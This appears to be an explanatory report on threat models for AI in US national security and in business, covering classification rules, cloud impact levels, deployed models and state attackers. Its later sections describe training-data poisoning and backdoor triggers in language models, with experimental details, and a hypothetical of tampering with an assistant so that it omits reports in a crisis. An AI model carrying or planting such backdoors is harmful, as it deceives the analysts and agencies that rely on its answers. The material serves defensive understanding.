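# Threat models for AI in national security and in business: state adversaries, cleared insiders and classified prompts

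## What a threat model is, and which AI systems handle national-security information

A threat model describes what an organization wants to protect, who might attack it, how an attacker could reach it and what damage would follow. Security engineers write one before choosing defences, because a defence only makes sense against a particular attacker. Encrypting a laptop's disk, for example, protects the files from a thief but not from an employee who has permission to open them. In recent years engineers have also had to write threat models for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These programs produce text in reply to text, and companies and governments use them to search, summarize and draft.

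The US military runs versions of the same commercial models that an insurer or a car-parts maker rents. But much of the government's information carries a legal marking that limits who may read it, and foreign intelligence services spend years trying to get it. A model's answer may also inform an assessment of another country's intentions or a decision to use force. Whether a defence that is good enough for the insurer is also good enough for the military depends on the threat model, which is easier to write down first for the commercial case.

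### The four parts, filled in for a business

A usable threat model has four parts. The asset is anything the organization doesn't want stolen, altered or made unavailable. The adversary is a person or group whose money, skill, patience and existing access are specified. The route is how that adversary could reach the asset, and the harm is what happens afterwards, and to whom. "Hackers might steal our data" specifies nearly none of this, so it can't be used to choose a defence. A threat model need not include probabilities. A risk assessment adds them by estimating how often each route is likely to work.

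A hypothetical but ordinary maker of industrial pumps, with two thousand employees, gives its staff an assistant that answers questions using the company's contracts, price lists, engineering drawings and personnel policies. The firm rents the model from a cloud provider, and staff sign in with their work accounts.

The assistant works from a context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. When an engineer asks which seal a 2019 order specified, a search program uses an index of the files to find the passages that seem closest to the question, then copies them into the context alongside the firm's standing instructions and the question. This step is called retrieval. The model then generates an answer from that text, a word or part of a word at a time. Answering does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so it keeps nothing from the exchange unless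 another program stores the text and puts it back into the context later. The model can also use tools. To do so, it writes a request in a set format, such as a database query or a command to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes into the context for the next step. A model that works through many such steps with little supervision is called an agent.

The pump maker's assets are its customer records, negotiated prices, drawings, staff members' personal data and, as in most companies, a few passwords saved in documents. Correct answers are also an asset, because a salesman who quotes a wrong discount from the assistant may have to honour it. Losing the service for a day matters least, since staff can go back to searching folders.

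Most of the adversaries want money. Criminal groups steal files and demand payment to keep them private, or sell stolen passwords. A salesman about to join a rival may want the price list. Other people mean no harm, such as a clerk who wonders what a colleague earns or an engineer in a hurry. A foreign intelligence service might be interested in pumps because some end up in warships and power stations, but a firm of this size rarely pays for defences against one, and they would probably fail if it did.

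Criminals commonly get in with a stolen password. A clerk can reach confidential files through a folder with overly broad permissions, and an AI assistant makes that old problem worse because a search that once took an afternoon now takes seconds. An engineer might expose a contract by pasting it into a free chatbot at home. An attacker can also break into the model's provider or use prompt injection, which means sending the firm a document that contains instructions for the model to follow.

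The harm is mostly financial, such as a ransom, a fine under privacy law, a lawsuit or a lost customer. These losses can ruin a firm, but insurers can price them, courts can compensate for them, and they fall mainly on the firm, its staff and its customers. If fixing a weakness would cost more than the expected loss, managers can choose to leave it unfixed. They need nobody's permission beyond what privacy law and their contracts require. They have much less of this freedom when the files belong to the government.

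### Classified and controlled information, and who may read it

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009 (Code of Federal Regulations, *EO 13526*, 2010), officials classify information by the damage to national security they can reasonably expect from its unauthorized disclosure. Information is Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave" damage. They must also be able to identify or describe that damage. The scale predates the order, since a regulation on the website CustomsMobile, based on the earlier Executive Order 12958, uses the same wording for Secret and Top Secret. The German broadcaster DW still listed the same three levels when it covered the Pentagon's AI agreements of May 2026.

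Under the order, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify the same or similar information, so a leaked diplomatic cable stays classified. The pump maker has no equivalent protection, and a drawing that leaks onto the web soon stops being a trade secret in law. A commercial model trained on the leaked cable could therefore repeat text that government employees must still handle as classified.

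In practice, the markings are an unreliable measure of the harm disclosure would do. The order, as published on govinfo, forbids classification where there is significant doubt about the need for it. Yet when the Air Force asked industry in August 2026 for software to help with classification, it described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In response, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools in October. A wrong marking binds everyone who handles the document until somebody corrects it, so a threat model has to follow the label even where disclosure would do little damage.

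Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, sits below the classified levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, defines CUI in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) as information that the federal government creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to handle under special controls. A drawing that the Navy sends the pump maker for a submarine contract is very likely CUI, but the firm's own catalogue is not, however much the firm wants to guard it. CUI can matter a good deal in wartime, and DISA's cloud tier for it also takes unclassified data that directly supports military operations.

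A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person may receive information marked up to a given level. Presidents have made most of the rules on clearances and access. Their executive orders have typically settled who may classify information, which levels exist, who may have access and how declassification works, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. Under the 2009 order, access requires a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need-to-know, meaning that the person's duties call for the particular information. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies the Sahel has no right to a Top Secret file on Chinese submarines. Information about some intelligence sources and military programmes is also held in compartments, which are open only to people the responsible office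 has individually admitted.

Folder permissions in a business, such as those on the pump maker's salary folder, work somewhat like need-to-know. If the firm's assistant retrieves a file for the wrong colleague, the result is short-lived awkwardness at the firm. But the same mistake with a compartmented file is an unauthorized disclosure under federal rules, even if both people hold the highest clearance and neither tells anyone.

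Under section 3552 of title 44 of the United States Code, a system that a federal agency or its contractor operates is a national security system if its use involves intelligence activities, cryptology related to national security, or the command and control of military forces, or if it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. A system also qualifies if it is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, with an exception for routine business such as payroll, logistics and personnel management. So does a system that must always follow the procedures that protect classified information. A system can therefore qualify without holding any classified documents. The designation determines which security requirements apply. FedRAMP, the government's ordinary approval scheme for cloud services, does not cover the requirements for national security systems,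 which come from a separate interagency body, the Committee on National Security Systems.

### Networks and impact levels

The Pentagon uses separate networks for different classification levels. NIPRNet carries unclassified work, including controlled unclassified information (CUI), and connects to the internet through access points that the department controls. SIPRNet carries Secret material, and JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries Top Secret material. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), an account of a disputed incident on NIPRNet, describes SIPRNet and JWICS as air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks.

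An air gap keeps out an attacker who has only an internet connection, but a model on SIPRNet still shares the network with many cleared people. According to DISA, customers for cloud services on SIPRNet include other federal agencies' Secret networks, partner networks and contractors who operate Secret systems for the department.

The Pentagon uses a second scale, called impact levels, for cloud services, where nearly all commercial language models run. Each level combines the sensitivity of the information with the consequences of losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist because the Defense Information Systems Agency merged them into levels 2 and 4.

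| Impact level | What it may hold | Usual connection for defence users | Classified data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and low-sensitivity unclassified information that is not CUI | Internet | No |
| 4 | CUI and other unclassified mission data | NIPRNet | No |
| 5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | NIPRNet | No |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet or other approved private circuits | Yes |
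| 7 | Information on the most highly classified systems | Outside DISA's guide | Yes |

The last row is less settled than the others. DISA's guide covers nothing above Secret, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls "Impact Level 7" a "semi-official term".

People easily read too much into an impact level. The authorization applies to one specific cloud service, not to the company that sells it, so approval of a military version of ChatGPT does not cover the ChatGPT on an officer's private phone. At level 6, the provider must run the service on infrastructure dedicated entirely to government and separate from everything else. DISA still expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product, so it presumably has the same flaws. The level also concerns where data may be held, not whether a model's answers are correct, so a model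 running at level 6 can still give wrong answers.

### What is in use

The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since President Donald Trump signed an order to that effect in 2025, though changing its legal name would take an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another executive order, under which executive agencies write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" (White House, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*). The order applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies need not alter earlier regulations or contracts, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

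Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every field, but President Trump's order applies "super intelligence" to the technologies that federal statute already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the passage quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. A recent official document with "super intelligence" in its title may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the president's science adviser has 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition for Congress to consider. Officials have also begun to use the new term. In October the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer described work to make supply data "SI-ready", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026).

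The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to the department's roughly three million military members, civilian employees and contractors. The War Department (2025) opened it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, which included retrieval and a link to Google Search. The department said every tool on the platform was certified for CUI and Impact Level 5. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), which went live as ChatGPT Mil on 31 August 2026. The department describes it as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. On the same day the department added Grok for Government, from a supplier it names as Starshield AI, and reported that the platform had more than 1.7 million unique users. Both new products are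 accredited for CUI at Impact Level 5.

The user count is a poor measure of how much people rely on the platform, since it includes anyone who signed in once in December. The department's figures on agents are even harder to interpret. In May it claimed that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that an unnamed official complained to a reporter in September that GenAI.mil gave him no programming access, no integration with his inbox and no way to build agents. These accounts could both be true if the department counts saved chatbot configurations as agents, or if access varies between offices. What counts as an agent matters for a threat model because a program that opens files by itself exposes different things from a chatbot that drafts memos.

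GenAI.mil is an entirely unclassified system, so an employee may give it a CUI supply plan but not a Secret one. In most respects it resembles the pump maker's assistant, but it is much larger, its files are more sensitive, and more determined people are trying to read them.

Commercial models also run on the classified networks, where less about their use is public. Anthropic's Claude was an early example. It ran as part of Maven, Palantir's software for bringing intelligence and battlefield data together for commanders, until the War Department fell out with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use the model. On 1 May 2026 the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight other companies that would deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense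 that some of the companies were still finalizing details, and the department gave no date for when the models would be available. In the same article, Breaking Defense mentioned, without naming a source, that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was complete, that Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to Vincent, he also said that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT versions and found Grok faster, which implies that both models were running there. The 90% figure comes from Michael alone, who has an interest in the outcome and did not say what it was a percentage of. Outsiders cannot inspect the systems to check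 it. Anthropic's court challenge was still going in late October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

On 27 October Michael asked a Pentagon advisory board to study how the department can adopt commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, the board will examine how vendors obtain authorization, accounts and network access, what physical facilities they need, and how they could reach customer data across classified networks. The department would already have answers to most of these questions if it had installed eight companies' products at both classified levels. The May agreements therefore probably gave the companies permission to start, and regular classified use is probably still concentrated in a few systems such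 as Maven.

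## State adversaries: their resources, patience and aims

A state adversary is a government, or a group working for one, that attacks for intelligence or military ends. It often breaks in the way a criminal would, with a stolen password or a deceptive email, but it can spend more on one target, wait longer and do more away from a keyboard. An intelligence service can tap a cable under legal cover from its own government, place someone in a job at the target, or threaten an employee whose parents live within its reach. Criminals need to profit from an attack, so if they can't get into a company's network within a month, they usually do better to try another company. Opportunists care even less about whom they attack, and go after whichever server a scan of the internet shows to be out of date.

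States also collect zero-days, which are software flaws that neither the maker nor the wider security community knows about, so even a target that installs every update immediately is still open to attack. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND notes that researchers had reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, code that much of the internet uses to encrypt traffic. Because capable attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, RAND expects a leading state to hold several unreported ones at any time.

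Governments rarely publish what they spend on cyber operations, and the available figures measure different things. According to press reports that RAND cites, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The Pentagon allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, but he was speaking to the committee that sets the FBI's budget. One allegation puts North Korea's spending at $400 million to $800 million, which is little better than a guess. Even if any of these numbers were off by half, a state would still have far more resources than a criminal gang.

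### RAND's five categories of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to withstand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, keeps the same definitions.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Level meant to stop it |
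|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
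| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, some skilled in human intelligence or physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

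The categories describe operations, so the same government can appear in two rows. RAND reserves OC5 for the few operations that the strongest states care about most, but it estimates that those states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A target that isn't a national priority can therefore still face an OC4 operation, with a hundred people working on it for a year.

The budgets cover only the operation itself. A state that already has the malware and listening posts pays little extra to reuse them, so defenders who estimate the cost of building an attack from scratch will tend to underestimate their risk.

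All of these figures are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and they agreed much more about the first three categories (OC1 to OC3) than about the last two (OC4 and OC5). RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, of which eight were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Those eight need state backing, so a company that plans only for criminals is unlikely to prepare for them.

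The head counts may also be going out of date. In guidance described by ExecutiveGov (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) warns that attackers now use AI to automate every stage of an intrusion. If ten people with good models can do what a hundred did in 2024, a criminal group could move up a row without hiring anyone.

### The levels, and the work towards SL5

RAND says that a system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most OC4 operations, but only that one could "plausibly" claim a system at SL5 would thwart most OC5 operations. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires protection equal to that of Top Secret information held in intelligence compartments. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Some of its experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an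 OC5 operation.

A year later, Sella Nevo, who led the study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against a top-priority state operation. He proposed that the US government pay for small secure data centres first and full-scale ones afterwards, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, released a first draft of what a laboratory would need to reach SL5, with input from security staff at AI laboratories and former government officials. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an OC5 attacker and a laboratory whose models are close to automating AI research. It covers mainly what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, because the group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028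 or 2029. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without the government's help.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft of 27 July, compares AI data centres with older supercomputing sites to find gaps in their security. A law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), links the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

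None of these levels matches the Pentagon's impact levels, which govern where data may be held. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map Impact Level 6 onto SL5 in a later version, but for now a buyer can't convert one into the other. RAND's 2024 levels cover theft of a model's weights but not attacks that alter the model or shut it down. A system with well-guarded weights could still give answers that an attacker has changed.

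Thiergart and colleagues later added research, inputs and outputs to the list of things to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added know-how, such as a new training method. Know-how is much harder to guard because an engineer can give it away in conversation. The experts at their 2025 workshop ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious threat.

### What a patient attacker does with access

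State adversaries show most of their patience after they break into a network. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA, the FBI and several allied agencies issued an advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, about a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon. The group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and the agencies saw signs that it had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

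During that time the group did very little. It used stolen accounts and the administrators' own tools, a method known as "living off the land", which leaves few unfamiliar programs for a scanner to find. In one case it probably copied the file that stores a network's passwords from three servers over four years, presumably to keep its stolen logins current. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war with the United States, because its targets and behaviour didn't fit ordinary espionage. China denies involvement, and the agencies haven't published all their evidence. The long stay is less surprising, since RAND's researchers write that most intrusions by advanced groups last years before anyone discovers them. The public cases are the ones in which the attackers were eventually found.

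A patient state adversary would find several things worth stealing in an AI system. The model's weights are the most expensive to produce and among the easiest to exploit, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. If an agency rents the same model as a private company, a thief can try to steal the weights from the laboratory without breaking into the classified network.

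An analyst's stored prompts show which foreign official the agency is watching and what it hasn't yet learned about him. The index behind a retrieval system often holds the text of the agency's documents, or points to where they are, so a thief finds the files already collected and arranged for searching.

An attacker who can edit the index or the assistant's standing instructions can alter its answers without stealing anything. They could leave everything working normally for years and then, in a crisis, make the assistant omit reports about one port. This is an inference from what Volt Typhoon did to utilities, and the 2024 advisory describes no such attack on an AI system. But such an attack would suit someone who wants an advantage on a particular day, and a defender who watches only for files leaving the network would miss it.

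The size of what an attacker wants also affects which defences work. Thiergart and colleagues propose isolated "weight enclaves" with a physical limit on how fast data can leave, so that the weights stay inside even if other protections fail. At a hypothetical limit of one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days, while copying a thousand-word prompt would take a twentieth of a second. Such a limit can therefore protect the weights but does almost nothing to protect prompts.

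### What an air gap stops and what it leaves open

An air gap prevents a thief abroad from logging in with a stolen password, and makes it hard for malware that gets onto the isolated network to send files out or receive new instructions. This stops opportunists and most criminals, who depend on easy remote access to many targets at once.

An air gap works less well against an attacker who can get a device or a person into the building. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached an isolated network, probably on USB drives. It didn't need to send anything back because its purpose was sabotage. An air gap therefore protects secrets better than it protects the correctness of a system's answers. Attackers don't need exotic equipment. RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a device.

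AI systems also need a steady supply of new model versions, software updates and documents from outside. Any of these can carry an attack, and a supplier might have tampered with the model before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a separate area until software and a human reviewer have checked it. They concede that no current method reliably detects hostile content from a sophisticated attacker. A laboratory could try to take in less data, but an intelligence agency can't do that to the same extent because much of its work is reading what foreign governments and armed groups write.

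When a software maker fixes a flaw, someone must carry the update across the air gap, check it and install it. Until then, anyone already inside the network can still exploit the flaw.

Many isolated networks also cover more than one building. The SL5 draft allows encrypted links between sites if they use two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The draft leaves open whether even this would hold against a state over long distances. If it doesn't, staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, and training one model across several sites might become impractical.

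Electronic equipment gives off signals that a nearby receiver can sometimes turn back into data. Classified facilities use shielding to block these signals, but standards for other data centres rarely recommend enough of it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

### The claim that Mythos broke into classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The Economist repeated the remark. *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the Economist passage but describes the claims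 as unverified. Some social media users then presented the remark as news that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

An unnamed US official later gave a narrower account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on a test and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but added that this did not mean it could exploit them in the same time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

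The Next Web (2026) likewise describes an exercise rather than an outside intrusion, and notes that the Associated Press account relies on that one official. When International Business Times published *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's version, and nobody had disclosed which systems he meant.

Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, also said in Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* that it would be "a mistake" to read the remark "literally". He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out the caveats.

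An authorized test very probably took place, and it probably found real flaws quickly. It remains unconfirmed whether Mythos entered "almost all" classified systems, or any of them. Neither the Associated Press nor Straight Arrow reports what access the testers started with, so the test can't show whether an air gap works. If they began with an account on a classified network, they had already crossed the gap, and the result would show only how fast an intruder can find weaknesses from inside.

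That would still matter a good deal, because it would shorten the part of an operation that has usually required skill and patience. The advantage also might not stay with the United States. More than 100 security experts and executives told the government in a letter that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press.

### Companies attacked by states, and the FBI breached by criminals

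State adversaries target businesses as well as governments. Private companies of all sizes own and run American critical infrastructure, as Fortune (2026) notes, so a campaign like Volt Typhoon's falls largely on businesses. In Operation Aurora, which Google traced to China in 2010, hackers stole trade secrets from Google and other leading US firms. They got in through targeted phishing, which is well within a criminal's abilities. RAND cites a report that the hackers could also have altered source code.

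State attackers can also reach a government through companies. In the SolarWinds attack, which the US government blamed on Russia's foreign intelligence service, the attackers hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network software. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says the backdoor reached 18,000 organizations and the attackers chose more than 200 of them as targets. An ordinary company like the pump maker could have been among the 18,000 even if Russia had no interest in it.

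AI laboratories have drawn similar attention, although the public evidence is thinner. In October 2024, OpenAI reported in *Influence and cyber operations* that a group it suspected of being based in China had emailed malware to OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user in need of help. The company said its filters stopped the emails. The attempt was far below OC5 and doesn't show how a laboratory would fare against a serious attack. But the SL5 draft takes a private laboratory as its main case, which implies that a company would face the most demanding attacks.

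The FBI's recent breach suggests that states are not the only attackers that threaten government. *FBI removes Accenture contractor after breach exposes employee data* (Raj, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have entered the bureau's jobs website in September through a flaw in PeopleSoft, Oracle's personnel software. The FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, said that a contractor had failed to install a security patch for the platform. He did not name the platform or the company, but Reuters' sources identified them as PeopleSoft and Accenture.

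The breach exposed descriptions of some employees' counterintelligence work, street addresses of human intelligence operatives, and medical and psychiatric records. The FBI hasn't disclosed how much of this the hackers took. A foreign intelligence service would want all of it to identify people to watch or pressure, and might be able to buy it from the thieves. Attackers at RAND's third level, using a flaw that already had a fix, could thus cause the kind of harm people usually associate with the fifth. The NSA guidance lists unpatched systems and weak authentication among the main weaknesses that attackers exploit.

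Government and commercial threat models therefore differ more in what the defender stands to lose, and who bears the loss, than in who attacks. Nevo observes that if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in protection, since a firm that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't may fall behind them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that each further layer of protection costs more, while most of the benefit goes to society.

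Unlike the pump maker, an agency that rents a model has to plan for foreign intelligence services, and it is also exposed wherever its supplier decided not to pay for security. Nevo proposed that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA test strategically important AI systems every three months by attacking them, using zero-days and physical break-ins that commercial testers can't reproduce.

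## Suppliers: who can tamper with the model or switch it off

An agency that rents a commercial model installs software that outsiders built, largely from text that other outsiders wrote. Most of the building happens before the model reaches a government site, so the agency's guards and air gaps don't protect that work. A foreign intelligence service that alters the model at that stage doesn't need to break into a classified network, because the agency will install the altered model there itself.

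### From training data to a classified server

In pretraining, developers collect an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web, and run a program that adjusts the model's weights until it predicts that text well. In post-training, they use smaller sets of examples, some written by contractors, to train the model to answer questions and decline certain requests. They then send the file of finished weights to whoever will run the model.

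| Stage | What happens | Who could alter the model or its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer gathers web pages, books, code and written examples | Anyone who can edit a site that the developer copies; contractors; data vendors |
| Training | Staff run the training code on thousands of chips | An employee; an intruder in the developer's network; the developer itself |
| Weights | The developer stores the file and sends it to the host | Anyone who can replace the file in storage or on the way |
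| Updates | The developer issues new versions, filters and fixes | The developer; anyone who controls the delivery channel |
| Hosting | A cloud company runs the model and the software around it | The host's administrators; the makers of its software and equipment |
| Support | Engineers diagnose faults and change settings | Engineers with access, and anyone whose instructions they carry out |

A classified deployment mainly changes the later stages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case between Anthropic and the Department of War, describes one such deployment in unusual detail. The department has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude check for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene.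 Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't change what the model does. Neither side disputed that Anthropic can't access the model once it is running on a national security system.

That arrangement prevents the supplier from interfering with a running model but does not address the first two rows of the table. The Pentagon's Claude went through a long training process at a private company, as did the models replacing it.

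### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding material to the training data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model is trained to predict what comes next, so if the phrase is repeatedly followed by a certain kind of text in the data, the model will learn to produce that kind of text after it. The rest of its behaviour barely changes, since almost all of the data is normal.

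In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, to poison it. Large models train on so much text that even 0.1% would be an impractical amount to plant. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

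Each poisoned document began with up to a thousand characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

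The researchers measured success with perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as noticeable damage, and the successful attacks ended above 200. In smaller experiments, they planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They also poisoned the post-training of existing models to make the models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

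An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to find backdoors like these, because even ten thousand questions will expose one only if a question contains the trigger. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the post-training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the model scored about as well on standard tests as a copy trained without the poison. It also behaved normally after phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed almost correctly would have seen nothing wrong.

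This is good evidence that a model's size doesn't protect it, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence that somebody could plant a useful backdoor in a leading commercial model. The researchers put the documents into the data themselves, but a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the post-training that commercial models go through, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. It is also unknown whether subtler behaviour, such as leaving one navy's ships out of summaries, would take many more examples than producing gibberish does.

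A criminal has little reason to plant a backdoor in a model, since he would have to wait months for its release and then hope that a suitable victim rented it. A state adversary can wait, and it could choose a trigger that rarely appears outside military work, such as the name of an exercise, so that the thousands of companies using the same model would never set it off. An air gap wouldn't help much, because the backdoor needs no outside signal if the trigger already appears in the documents that analysts read. No case is publicly known, though a well-made backdoor would be difficult to discover.

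### What a buyer can check

Buyers of ordinary software can check for tampering fairly well if the maker publishes the source code. Reviewers can read the code, and a careful buyer can sometimes rebuild the program and confirm that the result matches the copy on sale. *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review of the research by Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (October 2026), argues that these checks don't work for language models, even when a developer publishes everything. Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights, and the training data is too large to inspect thoroughly. Very few organizations could afford to repeat the training, and because each run produces different weights, repeating it wouldn't confirm that the published data produced the model the buyer received.

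An agency that rents a closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, usually gets less than that. According to Zingg and colleagues, outside users can only prompt the model, compare its style of answering with earlier samples to check whether someone has substituted another model, and rerun published tests. A digital signature or fingerprint on the weights file would add some protection by revealing any change made after the developer signed it, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the file.

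Researchers are working on methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model. According to the review, one of them has worked on models of about one billion parameters but isn't yet efficient enough for the largest. Mathematical proofs could confirm how a model was trained without revealing anything else about the training, but they still take too much computation. Developers can also train inside a sealed part of a processor that produces a record of what it ran, but the buyer then has to trust the processor's manufacturer. So far this has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning. Even after finding a backdoor, an investigator would struggle to tell whether the developer had planted it or had copied it unknowingly from the web.

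An agency can negotiate for more than a normal customer gets, such as the model's weights or training records, and it might weaken a backdoor by training the model further on clean data. Neither measure would let it certify a model as clean. The Pentagon has effectively accepted this, since in the Anthropic case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

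### The engineers behind the digital escorts

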